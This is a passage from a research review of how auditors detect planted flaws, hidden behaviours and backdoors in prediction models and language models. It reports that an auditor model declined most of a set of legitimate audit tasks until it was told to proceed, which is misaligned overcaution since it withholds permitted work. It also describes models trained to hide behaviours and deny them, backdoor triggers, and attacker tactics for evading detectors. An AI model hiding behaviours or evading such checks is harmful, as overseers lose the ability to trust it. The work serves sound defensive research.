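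Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran the experiment closest to the theory. They trained eight models to predict how patients fare in the six months after a stroke, using 25 facts about each patient from a large clinical trial. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy, giving 24 flawed models and eight clean ones. The models output risk in log-odds, a scale on which a drop of 1.0 lowers a 50% risk to 27%.

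| Planted flaw | Example | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low by 1.0 in one subgroup | women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 |
| Effect of a risk factor reversed | drowsiness lowers the risk | 21 of 24 |
| Sudden step of 1.0 in the risk | a jump above age 69 | 24 of 24 |

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could submit lists of invented patients and read the models' predictions, but it had no access to their weights, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It audited each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect.

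The subgroup flaws are hidden conditional policies with two or three conditions. They cover 6% to 13% of patients, so a random sample of 75 patients has a 99% chance of including someone from even the smallest subgroup. The auditor can also invent patients and make rare conditions common among them. One planted flaw reversed the effect of being unconscious, which changed the prediction for only 1% of patients. If the auditor makes each invented patient unconscious with probability one half, about half of them will show the flaw. Astra found this flaw in all three runs.

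The numerical output helps too. Suppose a model predicts too low a risk for women with a visual loss. The auditor can take one patient, vary only the sex and the visual loss, and read four predictions. If the two features acted separately, the visual loss would change the log-odds by the same amount for women as for men. The flaw makes the change 1.0 lower for women. If the models had answered only "high risk" or "low risk", the flaw would have changed the answer only for patients near the boundary. If all 25 inputs were yes-or-no features, 326 predictions would be enough to compare every pair this way: one for a patient with no features present, 25 with one feature and 300 with two. Another 2,300 would cover every group of three. Models also learn real interactions from data, so an unusual result only shows the auditor where to look.

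Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60% of those failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something that was present in the model but too small to pass, usually a small step in a model built from decision trees. For 15% of the 1,089 reports, the program could not find the problem in the model at all.

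Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, so a reported problem is weak evidence that a model has a planted flaw. Wang and Mannby's auditor had the same weakness. But Astra found the planted flaw in 69 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. An auditor who checked only the first problem in each report would have confirmed the planted flaw in 68 of the 72 runs on models with planted flaws, but would also have flagged a clean model in six of 24 runs.

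A short program that uses only queries did better than Astra, finding all 24 flaws. It searches for reversed risk factors, large steps, and subgroups defined by one to three conditions. Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which kinds of flaw they had planted, and they gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had no such list, but its prompt named the same three kinds of problem. Both therefore searched a fairly small class of candidates, and the experiment doesn't show how well either would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

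### What the weights added

Liu and Yang also let Astra read the weights of two of the neural networks. They scored its formula for each network by R², the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the formula reproduces. The average R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this comparison measures how well Astra described ordinary behaviour.

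In an earlier study of more networks, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks with 105 to 38,401 weights on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Some networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. Astra had a tool that ran calculations and gave it either the weights or only the predictions. With this tool, it recovered the relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks that had none. Predictions alone worked as well as the weights.

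One network in that study underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. Astra found this subgroup in all six runs with the tool. It tested the network on an invented population aged 18 to 90, with each yes-or-no feature equally likely to be present or absent. If the ages were evenly spread, the subgroup made up about 9% of that population, so finding a member took very few queries.

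Without the tool, Astra had to work from weights printed in the prompt. It recovered every relationship in networks with 353 weights, but in networks with 3,457 weights it recovered the two-value relationship in only one of three runs. It also declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. When Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue, it declined none of 24. An audit may therefore fail more because of the auditor's instructions than because the search is difficult.

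These results are consistent with the theoretical value of inside information. Reading the weights saves the most queries when random search would take millions, but here a few dozen patients were enough to include a member of the subgroup.

### Language models trained to hide a behaviour

Language models are harder to audit because they answer in text and the list of possible features is open-ended. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to produce 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They taught half the models with example conversations and half with documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

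The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run it could write up to 25,000 tokens and then make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if another language model judged at least one guess right. With plain chat, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The most effective tools were black-box tools with "scaffolding", in which a second language model writes many varied prompts and the tool returns all the answers together. The best one gives the audited model raw text to continue instead of a message to answer, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. The same technique without scaffolding did no better than plain chat.

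White-box tools gave smaller and less consistent gains. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, success stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, white-box tools reduced success by almost four percentage points. One tool that pushes the model's internal activations towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have.

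Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why a tool that reveals useful evidence may not help the auditor:

- The auditor may not use it. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the auditor never tried it.
- The tool can be a distraction. Auditors who read summaries of earlier automated tests sent about a third as many probes of their own.
- The auditor may not understand the evidence. One tool found internal features related to programming competitions in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the auditor went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

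Many of the behaviours are not rare. One model always flatters the user, and another tries to form an emotional bond, so an ordinary conversation can reveal either. Others depend on a subject that an auditor is likely to raise, such as animal welfare, and with plain chat the auditor identified a strong concern for it in 60 of 64 runs. Detection here depends on how often the auditor's questions contain the trigger, which can be very different from how often users' questions do.

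The behaviour most like a hidden conditional policy is Contextual Optimism. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely found this with plain chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. The auditor succeeded with a scaffolded tool that makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then tested how it treated such users. On models with the weaker training against confessing, the auditor found the behaviour this way in 15 of 16 runs when the model had been trained on documents, and in 14 of 16 when it had been trained on conversations.

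The theory explains why this tool is so useful. Half of the 6,000 training conversations demonstrated the hidden behaviour, so the trigger is much more common in text that imitates the training data than in prompts an auditor would invent. The tool gives the auditor some of the benefit of reading the training data without access to it.

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model has a hidden behaviour and the auditor is told to identify it. Some of the behaviours may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models on prompts meant to trigger their behaviours and compared the models with unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of their answers and clearly more often than the unmodified model. With the other six, an auditor could ask the right question and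 still see nothing unusual.

### Searching for the trigger of a poisoned model

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower problem in *ToxScreen*. They trained backdoors into about 800 models built from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In some, the trigger is the single token "pls" or the phrase "the year is 2027". In others, it is a concept, a writing style or a famous person as the subject of the conversation. The auditor knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, and has the model's weights, but not the training data or a clean copy of the model for comparison.

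Three of the search methods use gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. They repeatedly alter a string to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. None recovered a planted trigger. They instead found "jailbreaks", strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

A simpler method, token look-up, tries each candidate trigger on about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the behaviour appears. With about 24,000 candidates, this takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

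However, Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The test therefore shows whether an auditor would recognise the trigger on a list. The other candidates were random tokens. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including any particular token. An auditor could try the whole vocabulary with about 19 million answers, but a trigger made of two arbitrary tokens would have about 16 billion candidates.

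Recognising the trigger can also be hard. In one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the planted trigger made the model answer 97% of harmful requests, but half of the random tokens made it answer at least 53%. In a smaller Qwen model, 344 other candidates worked better than the planted trigger. Training the backdoor had made these models easy to jailbreak in general, which is a useful warning sign but doesn't reveal the trigger.

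Hughes and colleagues removed most of the false candidates by measuring how strongly the model's internal refusal signal still depends on the weights normally involved in refusing harmful requests. A planted trigger seems to bypass those weights, whereas most jailbreaks leave that dependence largely intact. In a blog post about the same project, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan combining this measure with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient methods.

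The post accompanies *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 workshop paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract opens with the same sentence as the abstract of ToxScreen and describes the same kind of benchmark, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. According to the ICML abstract, no technique reliably reveals backdoors, while ToxScreen reports that token look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Both can be true, because the look-up starts with the trigger on its list and still fails when many other tokens work as well.

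Triggers based on a concept were easier to set off than their designers intended. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, but phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the response, up to 97% of the time in one model. An auditor might therefore only need to name another prominent US politician, which makes the trigger much less rare than its training data would suggest.

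They also tried to hide the side effects of a backdoor by training models to match a clean copy on inputs without the trigger. This worked on three smaller models for a backdoor that makes answers very negative. On average, 68% of their answers were strongly negative with the trigger and 3% without it. For backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, the extra training mostly prevented the backdoor from forming, so the trigger worked only about 9% of the time. An attacker can therefore suppress some of the signals that would help an auditor, but not for every behaviour.

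Detection results can also depend on how strongly an attacker trains the backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how they planted backdoors because high accuracy on standard benchmarks might not carry over to real attacks. ToxScreen cites their finding that detectors are very sensitive to poisoning intensity, so it includes models with 1%, 5% and 10% poisoned data.

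### Searching for the hidden output

BAIT, the scanner described earlier, looks for a hidden sentence instead of a trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested it in 2025 on 153 models, some with backdoors and some without (*BAIT*).

Most of the backdoored models show their hidden behaviour only when one secret sentence appears in the operator's instructions and another appears in the user's message. Even if each sentence were only five tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, there would be about 10⁴⁵ possible pairs, too many for random search to find the right one in practice.

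The hidden output is much easier to find, because the model learns to complete the sentence even when the trigger is absent. Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the probability of each next word. For a backdoor that works 80% of the time, with 1% poisoned data and a hidden sentence of ten tokens, the bound is about 78% at every step.

BAIT estimates these probabilities from about 20 ordinary prompts, and the estimates can favour the wrong word. In one model, the hidden sentence began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the estimated probability was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". BAIT handles such cases by considering several possible words and looking one step further ahead. After "We have", the word "kidnapped" had a probability of 99%, while the most probable word after "We are" had only 17%.

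BAIT's main result is a ROC-AUC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen backdoored model scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time. Methods that searched for the trigger and the output together averaged 0.61, where guessing would give 0.50. BAIT also found the backdoors in three OpenAI models that exposed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Scanning took about five minutes for a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and 40 minutes for one with a 256,000-token vocabulary.

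An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to defeat it by scattering fragments of the hidden sentence through ordinary training answers. This succeeded when 20% of the training data were poisoned and another 20% contained fragments. But the quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by a third, and even without the trigger the hidden sentence appeared in about one answer in ten, which would make the backdoor easy to notice.

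Another way to find a backdoor is to make the model repeat its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so prompts that extract memorised text can leak some of them. A leaked example that contains the trigger is as useful to an auditor as a recorded incident. According to ToxScreen's review of earlier work, their scanner assumes a single fixed trigger phrase.

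### Reconstructing a trigger from internal features

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find an unknown trigger from a known response. They trained Llama 3.1 8B models to give a fixed response when a prompt concerned certain subjects. One model was meant to give it only for prompts about both fruit and snow sports, and another only for prompts that mentioned astrology and used prophetic language. Each backdoor produced the fixed response on more than 90% of triggering prompts and on at most 1% of others.

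Their simplest method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal values into features with short descriptions. It calculates which features would make the known response more likely. For the model with the fruit and snow trigger, the method pointed to features related to snow when the prompts were about neither subject, and to fruit when the prompts were about snow. An auditor should be able to recover a conjunction this way when internal values respond to each literal separately.

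The methods recovered the triggers of all three toy models, including one in a blind test where the researcher knew only the response. They failed in more realistic settings. For example, Qin and colleagues taught a model the false claim that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies. They knew that the model sometimes warned people about bananas, but could not recover the connection with peanuts. The toy backdoors may have been unusually easy because each response was fixed and related to its trigger, though the method still found the fruit trigger when given only the words "I won't answer".

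### Using explanations to judge a single input

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested a check that runs while a model is in use. The model sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, and briefly explains each decision. A backdoor changes the category when a text contains a secret word or sentence. The explanation then often has little to do with the text, because nothing in the text supports the wrong category. The check measures how much of the explanation's wording comes from the text and flags explanations that score unusually low.

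The check needs one query per text, plus 256 clean examples to set its thresholds. Liu and Zou tried it on every combination of two language models, five data sets and four kinds of trigger. In 37 of the 40 combinations, fewer than 2% of triggering texts escaped the check and received the attacker's category. In the worst combination, about half did. The check flagged at most 3.7% of clean texts, but if triggers were rare, these false alarms would far outnumber the triggering texts.

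The attackers in these cases had not tried to control the explanations. When Liu and Zou also trained a model to give plausible explanations for the wrong category, the check did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. Even when allowed to flag 10% of clean texts, it missed 69% to 92% of successful attacks. A more resource-intensive check, which asks the model to quote its evidence and then tests whether the quotations support its decision, still missed 46% to 63%.

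### How the results compare with the theory

The table gives a rough trigger density for each study. For the language models, these are estimates for ordinary or random prompts, because the studies don't measure density directly.

| Study | Trigger | Approximate density | Access | Success measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Yang, stroke models | subgroup with two or three conditions | 6% to 13% of patients | numerical predictions | names the subgroup: 24 of 24 runs |
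| Liu and Yang, simulated networks | subgroup with three conditions | about 4% of patients | predictions or weights, with a calculator | names the subgroup: 6 of 6 runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | none, a subject or a type of user | from nearly every conversation to a small share | chat, with or without other tools | one of ten guesses is right: 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Hughes and colleagues | word, phrase, concept or person | about 1 in 128,000 for a single Llama 3 token | weights and the behaviour to look for | trigger ranks first on a list that contains it: 14 of 28 |
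| Shen and colleagues | mostly two secret sentences | practically zero | output probabilities | separates backdoored from clean models: ROC-AUC 0.98 |
| Qin and colleagues | one or two subjects | low, but an auditor could guess the subjects | weights and the exact response | recovers the trigger: all three toy models, no realistic ones |
| Liu and Zou | secret word or sentence | practically zero | category and explanation | under 2% of triggering texts get through: 37 of 40 cases |

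When the trigger covers several percent of inputs, auditors find it almost every time with queries alone. When the trigger is a secret sentence, the successful methods either search for the output instead of the trigger, as BAIT does, or wait for a triggering text to arrive, as Liu and Zou do. The theory predicts this difference, but the studies also differ in their models, auditors and measures of success, so the share of inputs that the trigger covers may not explain all of it.

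The auditors also started with different amounts of knowledge. In their blog post, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim, partly because a normal model contains countless harmless conditional rules, such as answering in Spanish when asked to. BAIT is a partial counterexample, because it finds hidden sentences without knowing the aim, but only when their wording is nearly fixed. Haselhorst and colleagues designed their method to work without knowing the attacker's aim, and potentially without a trusted copy of the original model.

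No study in the table varies only the number of trigger conditions while keeping the behaviour fixed, so none directly measures how quickly the search gets harder as conditions are added. The closest evidence comes from experiments described earlier. Voyiatzis and colleagues triggered eight-bit hardware Trojans about as often as the density formula predicts, and Kaneko varied the number of required strings in a language model's trigger from one to ten. But Kaneko measured how many training examples a defender needs to learn the rule, not how many queries are needed to trigger it once.

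A direct test would plant the same behaviour behind triggers of different lengths, include clean models to measure false alarms, and count the queries before the first unsafe answer. The theory predicts how the results would depend on trigger length. In AuditBench, an auditor who spent 100 tokens on each message could send about 250 messages in a run. If each feature appeared in half of the messages, independently of the others, and the behaviour always appeared when triggered, 250 random messages would trigger a five-literal policy at least once in more than 99.9% of runs, a ten-literal policy in about 22%, and a 20-literal policy in about 0.02%.
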